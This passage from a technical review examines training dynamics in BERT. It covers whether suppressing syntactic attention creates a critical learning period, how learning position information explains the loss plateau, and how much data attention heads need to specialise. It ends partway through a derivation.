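In biology, a critical period is a stage of early development when missing some experience causes permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered early in life may never see well with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the training images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a set number of epochs (passes through the data), they restored the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs.

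If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its error rate could be up to three times normal. A blur lasting 40 epochs did the most harm when it started at around epoch 30, and little or none when it started late in training. Turning the images upside down instead left no lasting effect. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about images from noise.

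Chen and colleagues apply this idea to BERT in three places, and the passages do not agree:

| Passage | Claim | Result that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The alternative strategy transition seems to end a critical learning period | Long suppression prevents the jump in UAS |
| Related work | The suppressed behaviours are "immediately learned as soon as they are permitted", so these are not critical periods | Syntactic attention recovers after brief suppression |
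| Appendix on longer training | The critical learning period does not hold at scale | The gain from brief suppression disappears |

The statement in the related work section is true only of brief suppression, since the jump never occurred when suppression ended late. The appendix uses the term in yet another sense, to mean a temporary benefit, whereas Achille and colleagues use it to mean lasting harm.

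By Achille and colleagues' definition, long suppression is the only candidate for a critical period in BERT. When suppression is lifted late, the usual jump in UAS does not appear. A shrinking learning rate cannot be the reason, because at step 100,000 the rate was still about 91% of its peak. But Achille and colleagues trained their networks until they stopped improving, while BERT's loss was still falling at step 100,000. The only two-stage model with published scores at step 300,000 is the one whose suppression ended at step 3,000, so it is not known whether models released late eventually recover.

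The Fisher information measurements do not settle the question either. In the image classifiers, sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the Fisher information, which Achille and colleagues calculated using labels drawn from the network's own predictions. They warn that the plain gradient of the loss, which uses the correct labels, showed no clear trend and did not track sensitivity. Chen and colleagues used this plain gradient for BERT.

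### Critical periods in later language models

Research since 2023 has mostly varied the timing of the data. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a masked language model, and GPT-2 on German or Finnish and then on English. People usually learn a second language less well if they start late, but these models learned English about as well as models that saw both languages from the start, or better. A critical period appeared only when the researchers added a penalty for changing weights important to the first language. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) found no clear critical period in models trained on speech either.

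Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, got a different result. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, and mostly on English for the second half. These models ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start. The models trained on English from the start had also seen much more English, which probably explains part of the gap. Constantinescu and colleagues kept the amount of English equal when they compared learning two languages together with learning them in sequence. In separate tests on images, Harwani and Zheng found that the harm from misleading early data nearly disappeared in networks that were wide enough.

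These results make a permanent critical period for syntax in BERT less likely, since models of similar size can learn the grammar of a new language late. But they do not rule it out, because the penalty on syntactic attention blocks a way of processing text and leaves the text unchanged. Aoyama and Wilcox used the same kind of penalty in small GPT-2 models but kept it on throughout training, so the two-stage schedule still seems untested outside the original study.

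### Changing the loss during a transition

Models released near step 6,000 performed poorly, which led Chen and colleagues to suggest that a phase transition, in the loose sense of an abrupt change, is the worst time to change a model's regularization. They think a wrong step by the optimizer at that point might do damage that lasts to the end of training.

Training time does not easily explain the dip. Models released from the penalty at 6,000 steps had nearly as much ordinary training as those released at 3,000, and more than those released later, yet they did worse than both. One possible cause is that the heads had partly adapted to avoiding syntactic neighbours, and removing the penalty changed which attention patterns were best before any had become established. AdamW also sets its step sizes from a running average of recent gradients, which would be wrong for the new loss at first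 but should adjust fairly quickly.

Still, the general warning is based on one transition in one model. Step 6,000 also falls within the warm-up, when the learning rate was 60% of its peak and still rising, so the learning rate and the transition changed together. Moving the warm-up would separate them, and reducing λ gradually would show whether the sudden release matters. Another useful test would be to change some unrelated setting during the normal model's transition, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. If that did no harm, the problem would be specific to this penalty.

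### What this means for curricula

Chen and colleagues suggest that curricula, which traditionally start with easy data, rarely help at large scale because easy data may encourage simplistic strategies. They also compare early suppression to pretraining, which teaches a model general language before a specific task. The penalty similarly makes the model treat a passage more like an unordered bag of words before it learns sentence structure.

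A later paper, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), gives some support to the comparison with pretraining. It trained models on abstract data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. The abstract data helped most when it came first, helped less in the middle and gave no average improvement at the end.

The remark about curricula is less accurate now that developers routinely change the data during pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the common practice of adding more mathematics and code in the later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that the timing of specialised data often matters more than its share of the mixture. Neither these schedules nor the BERT experiments show whether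 starting with easy sentences works, because the schedules sort data by subject and quality more than by difficulty, and the BERT experiments changed the loss but not the order of the data.

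## Is the loss drop due to syntax, to word order or to attention learning in general?

BERT's loss probably drops mainly because the model learns to use word order. Until it can use its position embeddings, it can barely distinguish one masked token in a passage from another, and its loss stays high. Syntactic attention also depends on position information, which may be why it appears at the same time. Transformers show long plateaus and sudden loss drops even on tasks with no grammar, apparently because they are slow to learn where to attend.

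| Explanation | What ends the plateau | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Heads start linking words to their grammatical neighbours | Suppressing these links delays or weakens the drop |
| Word order | The model learns to use its position embeddings | Positions in an easier form bring the drop forward, and a model without positions never has one |
| Attention in general | Heads learn which tokens matter for the task | Similar drops occur on other tasks, and supplying good attention patterns removes the plateau |

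More than one of these can be true, since a head has to learn both word order and syntax through its attention.

### Why a model needs positions to tell gaps apart

BERT replaces most hidden words with the same mask marker. Without position information, every mask marker in a passage would start with the same vector. Each layer applies the same calculation to every token, so these vectors would stay identical, and the model would make the same prediction for every marker.

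A passage of 512 tokens contains about 61 mask markers under the standard recipe. Suppose a model without positions were given the list of 61 missing words, but not where each one belonged. If the words were all different, its best prediction would give each a probability of 1/61, for a loss of ln 61, or 4.1. Repeated words would lower this somewhat, but it would still be far above the normal BERT's loss of 1.77 after 100,000 steps.

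*Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) tested how much position information matters to BERT. It used sentences from an artificial grammar, for which the true probabilities of the hidden words could be calculated. With one hidden word per sentence, BERT did about as well without position embeddings as with them, but the difference grew as more words were hidden. Without position embeddings, the model's predictions stayed close to the probabilities given an unordered list of the visible words, so it had not found another way to recover the order.

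### How positions change the plateau

In *DecBERT*, Luo, Xi and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-base on English Wikipedia with the same batch size and peak learning rate as Chen and colleagues. The loss fell for the first 1,000 steps, barely changed until step 8,000, fell sharply until step 10,000 and then declined slowly. A second BERT, without position embeddings, had almost the same loss until the sharp drop, but its loss then levelled off while the first model kept improving.

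They also tried giving BERT information about word order by adding causal masks to the first two layers. A causal mask stops a word from attending to the words on one side of it. In "dogs chase cats", a left-to-right mask lets "chase" receive information from "dogs" but not from "cats". In "cats chase dogs", "chase" receives information from "cats" instead, so the two sentences produce different vectors even without position embeddings. One version had left-to-right masks in both layers, and the other had a right-to-left mask in the second.

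The table shows each model's perplexity on held-out text after 200,000 steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so 4.28 corresponds to a loss of 1.45 and 353.97 to a loss of 5.87.

| Model | Without position embeddings | With position embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 353.97 | 4.28 |
| Masks in the same direction | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Masks in opposite directions | 4.59 | 4.07 |

With causal masks, BERT hardly needed position embeddings. When it had both, the plateau shortened from about 7,000 steps to 3,000.

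In another run, Luo and colleagues replaced the learned position embeddings with fixed sinusoidal ones, which Vaswani and colleagues had used in the original transformer. These represent a position by sines and cosines of different frequencies. The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the distance between the positions:

$$p_i \cdot p_j = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{i-j}{10000^{2k/d}}\right)$$

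Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. Learned embeddings start out random, so the vector for position 17 is no more similar to the one for position 18 than to the one for position 400. The network has to learn from the training text which positions are close together. Sinusoidal embeddings already contain this information, and a head that can attend to the next word at one position can do so at every position. With these embeddings the plateau disappeared, although the loss later in training was higher than with learned embeddings.

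This is good evidence that learning to use positions ends the plateau. The dive in the ordinary BERT finished just as the learning rate peaked at step 10,000, but the causal masks moved the dive under the same learning rate schedule. The main weaknesses are that each pretraining run used only one seed and that Luo and colleagues did not measure UAS or BLiMP accuracy. Their dive also came more than 10,000 steps earlier than the drop Chen and colleagues saw. The two are probably the same event, given how similar the models and settings are, but nobody has measured position learning and syntactic attention in the same run.

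Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025) later found models that apparently never left the plateau. For *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, they trained 21 RoBERTa models, three for each of seven languages: one with learned absolute positions, as in BERT, one with relative positions, which encode the distance between two tokens, and one with no positional encoding.

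No model without positions reached a loss below 6. Models with relative positions improved sooner than those with absolute positions and reached a lower loss. In English and Hebrew, the models with absolute positions did not converge. Tatariya and colleagues tested whether swaps of two neighbouring words could be detected from the internal vectors of these two models, and accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance level. The result fits the idea that a model stays on the plateau until it learns to use word order, although the settings may have suited absolute positions badly.

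### Why syntactic attention would appear at the same time

The word "the" might occur 30 times in a passage. Without position information, all 30 copies would have the same query and key, so any head would treat them identically. The UAS probe would then pick the same noun as the parent of all 30, and could be right about only a few. Clark and colleagues found that the best head in a fully trained BERT picks the right noun for 94.3% of determiners, which would be impossible without position information.

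Positions matter less for rarer words. If a passage contains "ugly" once and only one thing that is likely to be ugly, a head could match them by meaning. But most sentences contain many words that recur throughout the passage, and a head needs positions to match each copy to its sentence. We should therefore expect UAS to stay low until the model can use positions, whether or not syntactic attention causes the loss to drop.

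Some of the rise in UAS may reflect word order alone, since a head that attends to a nearby word will often find the right parent. Plotting the score of the best fixed-offset rules next to the UAS curve would help test this. If UAS stopped rising near this baseline, that would show that the heads had learned to attend by distance. A rise well above it would be better evidence of syntax.

Word order also explains why the model improves even on very short segments during the drop. For example, a word right after "to" is likely to be a verb, but knowing only that "to" appears somewhere in the passage barely helps the model predict the word.

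### The suppressed model must use word order too

Chen and colleagues trained a model with a permanent penalty on syntactic attention, and it reached a loss of 1.76. A model without positions could not reach a loss nearly this low, so the penalized model must have learned to use positions despite having little syntactic attention. Most of the fall in loss therefore does not require the kind of attention that UAS measures.

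This also means we can't take the idea that the suppressed model relies on word association too literally, because the model must be using some information about word order.

The loss improved early in both the suppressed and the encouraged model. If slow learning of syntactic attention had caused the plateau, the penalty should have made it longer. Word order may explain both results. Most dependency links are short, so a head that learns to attend to syntactic neighbours, or to avoid them, has to learn something about which positions are close together. Both the penalty and the reward might therefore have helped BERT learn its position embeddings.

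Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to compare the position embeddings of the normal, suppressed and encouraged models at step 6,000. If the vectors for neighbouring positions had become similar in the suppressed and encouraged models but not in the normal one, the early improvement would probably be due more to word order than to competition between strategies.

### Outlier dimensions and the danger of coincidence

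Another change inside BERT has coincided with a fall in the loss. After each layer, a step called LayerNorm rescales every token's vector, then multiplies each of its 768 numbers by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that a few dimensions of the vector have both a scaling factor and a bias that are unusually large or small in many layers. They call these outlier dimensions.

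BERT-base has two such dimensions. Setting their scaling factors and biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen dimensions raised it only to 2.31.

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller BERT with eight layers to see when the outliers emerge. The scaling factors and biases began to spread out at about step 50,000, roughly when the loss began to fall. Kovaleva and colleagues left open whether one caused the other. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues then pointed out in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) that the learning rate warm-up had ended at the same time. The end of the warm-up could have affected both the outliers and the loss, so the timing is weak evidence of how they were related.

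Puccetti and colleagues also examined one of the public MultiBERTs runs. They removed the outliers from successive checkpoints that had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This clearly lowered accuracy only in checkpoints after step 80,000. UAS in these runs had levelled off by step 20,000, so the model seems to have come to depend on its outliers well after the transition.

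It is still unclear what the outliers do. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that links them to position, and suggest that they reflect the model starting to use its position embeddings during the dive. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the affected numbers correlates with how often a token occurs in the training text, and that removing the outliers also removed much of the attention to special tokens. Both accounts could be right. Either way, a striking internal change such as this can easily look like the cause of a drop.

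The same caution applies to syntactic attention. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the warm-up ended too early to be an immediate trigger for the drop, but the researchers did not measure position learning, so they can't rule it out.

### A sudden drop without any grammar

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer BERT to fill in missing numbers in seven-by-seven grids with a hidden regularity called low rank. In a rank-1 grid, the simplest case, every row is a multiple of every other row. If one row is 1, 2, 3 and another is 2, 4 and a gap, the missing number must be 6. They used rank-2 grids, where each row is a mixture of the same two patterns, and hid 30% of the numbers.

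The model had to predict the whole grid, and the loss was the average squared error. The loss changed little for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly at about step 15,000. The learning rate was constant, with no warm-up, and every step used new grids, so neither a change in the learning rate nor repeated data can explain the drop.

Before the drop, the model copied the visible numbers and put roughly 0 in every gap. We can check this from how the researchers generated the data. Each number was the sum of two products of random numbers between -1 and 1, which gives it a variance of

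$$2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 0.222$$

The model's average squared error on the gaps was 0.2236, close to the value of about 0.222 expected from a model that always guesses 0. Forcing every attention head to spread its attention evenly did not change its error, so attention was contributing almost nothing.

After the drop, the error on the gaps was 0.0128, and making the attention uniform raised it to 0.2183. Some heads now attended to numbers in the same row, and others to numbers in the same column. Numbers that share a row or column are relevant to each other, much as a verb and its object are in a sentence. Shuffling the position embeddings raised the error to 0.5687, which is worse than guessing 0 every time.

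Gopalani and colleagues then reset one component at a time to random values, froze the others in their fully trained state and trained the reset component again:

| Component trained again | Plateau |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | none |
| Feed-forward networks | none |
| Attention | yes, but the drop came earlier than in normal training |
| Position embeddings | the longest, with a drop just before step 40,000 |

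The method may partly explain the long plateau for position embeddings, because the new embeddings had to fit attention heads that could no longer adapt. In normal training, the two develop together. Still, attention and positions were the slow parts of this model, as we would expect from Luo and colleagues' results. The grids contain no words, so BERT's training can produce a plateau and a sudden drop without involving grammar.

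### What happens if the model gets good attention in advance?

Gopalani and Hu tested more directly whether attention causes the delay. One of their tasks gives a transformer 16 numbers and asks for the sum of each number and the one before it, with the total wrapping around at 17. (The first number only has to be copied.) For each answer, the model needs to attend to just one or two positions, so it is easy to measure how much of its attention goes to the right places:

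$$\text{attention progress} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of correct pairs. This measure rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, much of it while the loss was barely changing.

They then multiplied the attention on the correct pairs by a constant. A factor of 10 made the model learn faster, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau. In other runs, they froze the attention weights and embeddings from a fully trained model and trained the rest from scratch, which eliminated the plateau. The plateau remained when they supplied only good embeddings or only a good feed-forward network, so the advantage came from the attention patterns.

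In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with text. They trained left-to-right transformers on short biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. The models quickly learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals.

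To test whether attention was responsible, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one run and started a second run from the same initial weights. In the second run, they replaced the model's attention patterns with those that a saved checkpoint produced for the same text. When the checkpoint came from after the plateau, the second run had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from the untrained model, probably because the model at first attended to words that showed what kind of fact was coming, such as a birthplace, at the expense of the person's name.

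They argue that poor attention slows learning because errors do not reach the relevant words. A head's output for word *i* is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient that word *j*'s value vector receives from word *i* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \alpha_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

If attention is spread evenly over 512 tokens, the relevant word has a weight of about 0.002. With a weight of 0.8, the same error would produce a gradient about 400 times as large. Better attention therefore helps the model learn more useful values, which in turn strengthen the training signal for attending to that word. This feedback could explain why progress is slow at first and then very fast.

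But attention can't be the whole explanation, because Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases in a recurrent model, which has no attention of this kind. The plateau also lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the biographies, which suggests that the model needed several exposures to the same person before it could learn anything specific about them.

The comparison with BERT is also imperfect. In Gopalani and Hu's simple task, attention improved gradually before the loss dropped, but in BERT, attention to syntactic neighbours rises abruptly even when Chen and colleagues measure it without a threshold. Weakening the correct attention prolonged the plateau in the simple task, whereas penalising syntactic attention in BERT made the loss fall sooner. If BERT's plateau also lasts until the model learns good attention patterns, those patterns are probably more basic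 than the ones that link words to their grammatical neighbours.

### Has anyone measured UAS with different position encodings?

The most useful experiment would track UAS computed from attention weights throughout training while changing only how the model represents positions. No published study seems to have done this, but several are similar.

*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) evaluates a masked language model with a built-in component for inferring dependency links. After training, the model had higher UAS and lower perplexity with relative positions than with learned absolute ones. But ordinary BERT has no such component, and the comparison does not show when the links appeared during training.

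Other studies report UAS from a parser trained on top of the language model, so a high score does not show whether individual heads track syntax. In *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings*, Ghosh, Vashishth and colleagues (2024) set BERT's position embeddings to zero during fine-tuning. UAS fell most in languages such as Chinese and Vietnamese, where words rarely change form, and much less in Finnish and Turkish, where word endings show more of the grammar.

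Tatariya and colleagues did not find this pattern when they trained models without positions from the start. Even in Basque, which has very flexible word order, the parser scored about 40 points lower without positions than with relative positions. Their score also required the parser to name the relation correctly. Ghosh and colleagues used models that had already learned from word order during pretraining, which may have made them less dependent on it later.

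Recent encoders also benefit from combining syntax with positions. In *Beyond Sequence Order*, Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu (2026) added simple labels from a parser to RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, which each represent positions differently. BLiMP scores improved in all three, by up to 2.3% in relative terms.

Riaz and colleagues also compared ways of adding the syntactic labels to the attention scores in a left-to-right model. Adding the labels as a separate term worked less well than using them to strengthen or weaken the model's existing preference for certain distances. This fits the idea that syntactic attention builds on positional attention. However, these models got their syntax from a parser, and Riaz and colleagues did not examine when the syntax became useful.

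### Which explanation fits which part?

The difficulty of learning to attend by position best explains the plateau. Luo and colleagues shortened or removed it by making word order easier to use, and the experiments on grids, sums and biographies suggest why learning where to attend takes so long. Slow learning of syntactic attention explains the plateau poorly, because penalizing syntactic attention did not lengthen BERT's plateau.

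Word order also explains most of the drop. Once the model can tell the masked positions apart, it can improve its predictions for nearly all of them at once, and the feedback between attention and values may make the improvement steep. Syntactic attention may lower the loss further, since the model trained with it suppressed never caught up with the normal one, although the penalty used to suppress it could account for some of that difference.

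The simultaneous jump in GLUE scores does little to show which explanation is right. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) compared checkpoints of an ordinary RoBERTa with models pretrained on text whose words were in random order. On some tasks, natural word order began to help only after 30 to 50 passes through the text, whereas the loss of Chen and colleagues' BERT dropped during roughly the first pass.

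The evidence that syntactic attention matters is strongest for the later gain in grammar. The model with suppressed syntactic attention could use word order, but it did much worse on BLiMP than a normal model that was equally good at predicting hidden words. Learning to use word order is therefore not enough for normal grammatical ability.

Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with sinusoidal or relative positions would test this division. If the plateau disappeared but BLiMP accuracy still rose only after UAS did, the drop in loss and the gain in grammar would be separate events that occur close together because the position embeddings are learned. If UAS and BLiMP accuracy instead rose gradually from the start, BERT would acquire syntax suddenly mostly because of how it learns positions.

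## How much data does syntactic attention need before it appears?

In a small BERT, syntactic attention appears abruptly once the training set is large enough, and 60,000 short text sequences suffice. On much smaller sets, the network memorises the text instead, even after hundreds of passes through it. Catteau and colleagues, who reported this in November 2026, also analysed a far simpler attention model in which they could calculate how much data heads need to specialise.

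### Training on fixed datasets

In ordinary pretraining, the number of updates and the amount of text rise together. When syntactic attention appeared in Chen and colleagues' BERT, the model had gone through 20,000 updates and processed about 2.6 billion tokens, most of them for the first time. The delay could mean that the weights needed that many updates, or that the model needed that much text before syntactic attention became useful.

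To separate the two, Catteau and colleagues fixed the amount of text and let training run. They used BERT-small, which has 4 layers with 8 heads each, and sequences of 128 tokens. The smallest dataset had 1,000 sequences, and the others ranged from 3,000 to 60,000 in steps of 3,000. With five seeds for each size, this makes 105 runs. Every run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so all the models did the same amount of training on very different amounts of text:

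| Sequences | Tokens of text | Tokens to predict | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 million | 19,000 | 2,560 |
| 12,000 | 1.5 million | 230,000 | 213 |
| 60,000 | 7.7 million | 1.15 million | 43 |

They also chose the masked tokens once and kept them fixed. BERT's training usually masks different tokens each time a passage repeats, which turns one passage into many different training examples and makes it less clear how much data the model was trained on.

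A network that sees the same text hundreds of times starts to memorise it, so its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. Catteau and colleagues therefore saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and scored each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 2,048 separate sequences, a method known as early stopping.

UAS rose sharply as the datasets grew. Longer runs of 15,000 steps used 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences. Models trained on too little text overfitted early, and their loss never dropped suddenly. When there was enough text, the loss dropped and UAS jumped, much as in Chen and colleagues' runs, and UAS then stayed at its new level. The run on 5,000 sequences made 768 passes through its text, but the extra passes did not make up for the small dataset.

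The UAS in these experiments is stricter than the original because it uses a single head, with attention read in a single direction, for every relation, whereas Chen and colleagues' formula pools the best head for each relation. Values from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Catteau and colleagues worked from Chen and colleagues' published code, but the two papers give different formulas. The single-head score also favours a head that is fairly good at many relations over a group of specialists, which makes it an awkward measure of specialisation.

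The separate scores for the four most frequent relations are more informative, because each score uses the attention head that does best on that relation. These relations link nouns to their prepositions, determiners and modifying nouns, and link subjects to their verbs. All four scores began to rise sharply at about the same dataset size.

The relations would appear at the same dataset size if they depended on a shared skill. Using word order is an obvious candidate, but this is only a guess because Catteau and colleagues did not vary how the model represents positions. The relations could also have slightly different thresholds that look the same because neighbouring dataset sizes differ by 3,000 sequences.

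### Does the threshold depend on how the model trains?

The critical number of sequences depends to some extent on the learning rate. Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment with four learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0004, using two seeds. UAS rose and levelled off at all four, so the effect itself does not depend on one particular rate. The critical number shifts because early stopping limits how far the weights can move before the model overfits, and the learning rate affects which solutions the model passes through on the way.

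So no single number describes how much text syntactic attention needs. Catteau and colleagues propose a cleaner experiment, which would add an explicit penalty on large weights, train every model until it stops improving, and check whether different training procedures give the same threshold.

The results also varied more from seed to seed near the threshold. Physicists see a similar increase in variation near certain phase transitions, where small disturbances have large effects. Catteau and colleagues suggest using this variation to find thresholds in other models. The variation can also make the averaged curve look more gradual than any single run, because if two of five runs have jumped and three have not, their average lies in between.

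### Was the original BERT short of text?

A lack of data probably doesn't explain why syntactic attention didn't appear in Chen and colleagues' BERT until step 20,000. The largest dataset here held 7.7 million tokens, and their model processed that much in its first 59 steps. Even if BERT-base needed 100 times as much text as BERT-small, it would have had enough by about step 5,900.

The comparison is rough, because BERT-small is a smaller network and its heads attend over 128 tokens instead of 512. Still, the gap is so large that slow optimisation explains the original delay much better than a shortage of text does. This agrees with the experiments on grids and invented biographies, where transformers were slow to learn where to attend.

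Syntactic attention therefore seems to need enough text for it to improve predictions on new passages, and enough updates for the model to find it. In ordinary pretraining, the model sees enough text almost at once, and the rest of the delay is the time the updates take. Catteau and colleagues nevertheless see a connection between the two requirements, which they explain using the simpler model.

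### An attention model simple enough to solve

In the simplified task, the model has to output the one token in a sequence that contains a signal. Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also has a weak signal added to it.

Each of the $H$ heads has a single trainable vector, which serves as its query for every sequence, while the tokens themselves serve as keys and values. The model averages the outputs of the heads. If $a_{h\ell}$ is the attention of head $h$ to token $\ell$, and the informative token is number 1, the error for large $D$ is

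$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_{h1}\right)^2 + \sum_{\ell \ge 2}\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_{h\ell}\right)^2\right]$$

With five tokens and evenly spread attention, this is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/2, or 0.4. It is zero if every head puts all its attention on the informative token.

In one example, where $D$ is 2,000, the signal has a length of about 1.4, much smaller than the noise in each token, which has a length of about 45. But the noise is spread over 2,000 directions, so its typical size in any one of them is only 1. A head that has learned the signal's direction can therefore detect it, while a head pointing in a random direction has almost no chance.

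The signal combines a few hidden directions, called features, that are the same in every sequence. The first version of the task has two features. One always has the same sign, and the other flips between plus and minus at random. A head that points along the flipping feature attends to the right token when the sign is plus, but attends away from it when the sign is minus. Two heads pointing in opposite directions cover both cases, so this feature is useful only if the heads specialise.

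Catteau and colleagues treat UAS as a rough counterpart of the alignment between heads and features, with syntactic relations as the hidden features of language. The comparison leaves out a lot because the model has only one layer and its independent tokens have no sentence structure.

The model trains on $N$ sequences by minimising the summed error plus a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared size of the weights. This λ is ordinary weight regularization and has nothing to do with the syntactic regularizer. The main quantity is the number of training sequences per dimension, $\alpha = N/D$, also known as the sample complexity. (In the earlier formulas, α was an attention weight.)

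### Heads can differ without being useful

As α grows, the version with two heads and a flipping feature can pass through three phases:

| Phase | The two heads | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | are identical | the constant feature |
| Symmetry-broken | differ, but only in directions unrelated to the features | the constant feature, plus accidental patterns in the training data |
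| Specialised | point in opposite directions along the flipping feature | both features |

The middle phase occurs only when λ is small. The weights can then be larger, and the model uses the difference between its heads to fit noise in the training set. This delays specialisation, so the model needs more data before it recovers the flipping feature. With a larger λ, the heads stay identical until they specialise.

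BERT heads with clearly different attention patterns may have learned nothing that helps on new text, so it is better to look for heads that match a known structure, using a measure such as UAS, than for heads that merely differ.

To locate the phases, Catteau and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics. The calculation requires the average of $\ln Z$ over all possible training sets, where $Z$ is a sum over all possible weights that favours those with a low training loss. That average is very hard to compute directly, but the average of $Z^n$ is manageable when $n$ is a whole number, since it describes $n$ copies of the model trained on the same data. The method then uses the identity

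$$\mathbb{E}[\ln Z] = \lim_{n \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^n]-1}{n}$$

and extends the formula for whole numbers down to $n = 0$. This extension is not a rigorous proof. The calculation also assumes that the copies are interchangeable, which is safe in many problems with a single minimum. The loss here can have several, so it is a real assumption.

Catteau and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations, training the attention layer in 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions with ten seeds. They started from random weights and removed any accidental alignment with the features before training. The errors and alignments matched the predictions, though the researchers consider the predictions least secure when λ is small, because the assumption of interchangeable copies is most likely to fail there.

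### What counts as a phase transition?

Chen and colleagues used "phase transition" loosely, for an abrupt change during training. In the strict sense, it is a point where some quantity becomes non-analytic as the system grows to infinite size, which means that no single power series describes it on both sides of the point. A simple function shows why the infinite size matters:

$$g_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\ln\left(1+e^{nx}\right)$$

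This curve is smooth for any finite $n$ and has a true corner only in the limit as $n \to \infty$. It is close to 0 when $x$ is well below zero and close to $x$ when $x$ is well above zero. The bend between these two stretches runs from about -0.3 to 0.3 when $n = 10$, and from about -0.003 to 0.003 when $n = 1{,}000$.

In the solvable model, $N$ and $D$ grow to infinity together while their ratio α stays fixed. The alignment with the flipping feature is exactly zero up to a critical value $\alpha_c$ and rises continuously above it. Physicists call this a second-order transition. The test error is continuous at $\alpha_c$, but its slope changes abruptly there.

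A strict phase transition can therefore look more gradual than an ordinary rapid change, so the steepness of BERT's curves is not evidence for one. Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment on a network of fixed size can prove that a phase transition exists, but they still think their BERT results "strongly suggest" one. That seems too strong for a single network size, because a smooth but rapid change would produce the same curves.

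Comparing models of several sizes would give better evidence. If BERT has a real transition, the rise in UAS should become sharper as the network and its dataset grow together. Someone would first have to work out what plays the role of $D$ in BERT, since doubling the length of its vectors also changes the number of weights and perhaps the difficulty of the task. Catteau and colleagues suggest experiments at different model sizes to find the right scaling.

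### Strong features come first

In a second version of the task, every feature has a random strength that averages zero, so the model cannot find the informative token until its heads specialise. Catteau and colleagues worked through an example with four heads, five tokens and two features, whose strengths have variances of 5 and 4. With very little data, the model recovers neither feature, and adding data at first raises the test error because the model fits noise. Once the amount of data reaches a threshold, the model recovers the stronger feature, and at a second, higher threshold it recovers the weaker one too.

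They call this cascade a statistical form of simplicity bias. For Chen and colleagues, simplicity bias concerns which solutions a network reaches first during training. In the cascade, the best possible solution to the training objective lacks the weaker feature when data is limited, so even a perfect optimizer would need more data to learn it.

An ideal statistical method that knew how the data were generated would begin to detect a feature of variance $\nu$ at $\alpha = 1/\nu^2$. This is 0.04 for the stronger feature and 0.0625 for the weaker one, or 160 and 250 sequences when $D$ is 4,000. The attention layer needs more data than this, so the thresholds at which its heads specialise depend on the architecture and the training objective as well as on how much information the data contain.

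Catteau and colleagues found a similar cascade in a transformer that predicts the next token in an artificial sequence. Each token depends on three groups of earlier positions, which differ in importance. Models trained on more data used more of these groups. This example is closer to language modelling because the tokens depend on each other.

BERT-small, however, showed no such order among its four most frequent relations. If syntactic relations behaved like the features in the model, we would expect the more frequent or more predictable ones to appear at smaller dataset sizes. Perhaps the relations' thresholds are too close together to distinguish, or the relations all depend on the same earlier step. Testing rarer relations would help, though their scores would be noisier.

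### Why the same number governs data and time

Catteau and colleagues connect the two kinds of threshold through the curvature of the loss. When a head has no alignment with a feature, the loss is flat to first order, like the top of a ridge. How steeply it falls away on either side is described by the curvature, $C$. If $m$ is a small alignment with the feature, the average error is approximately

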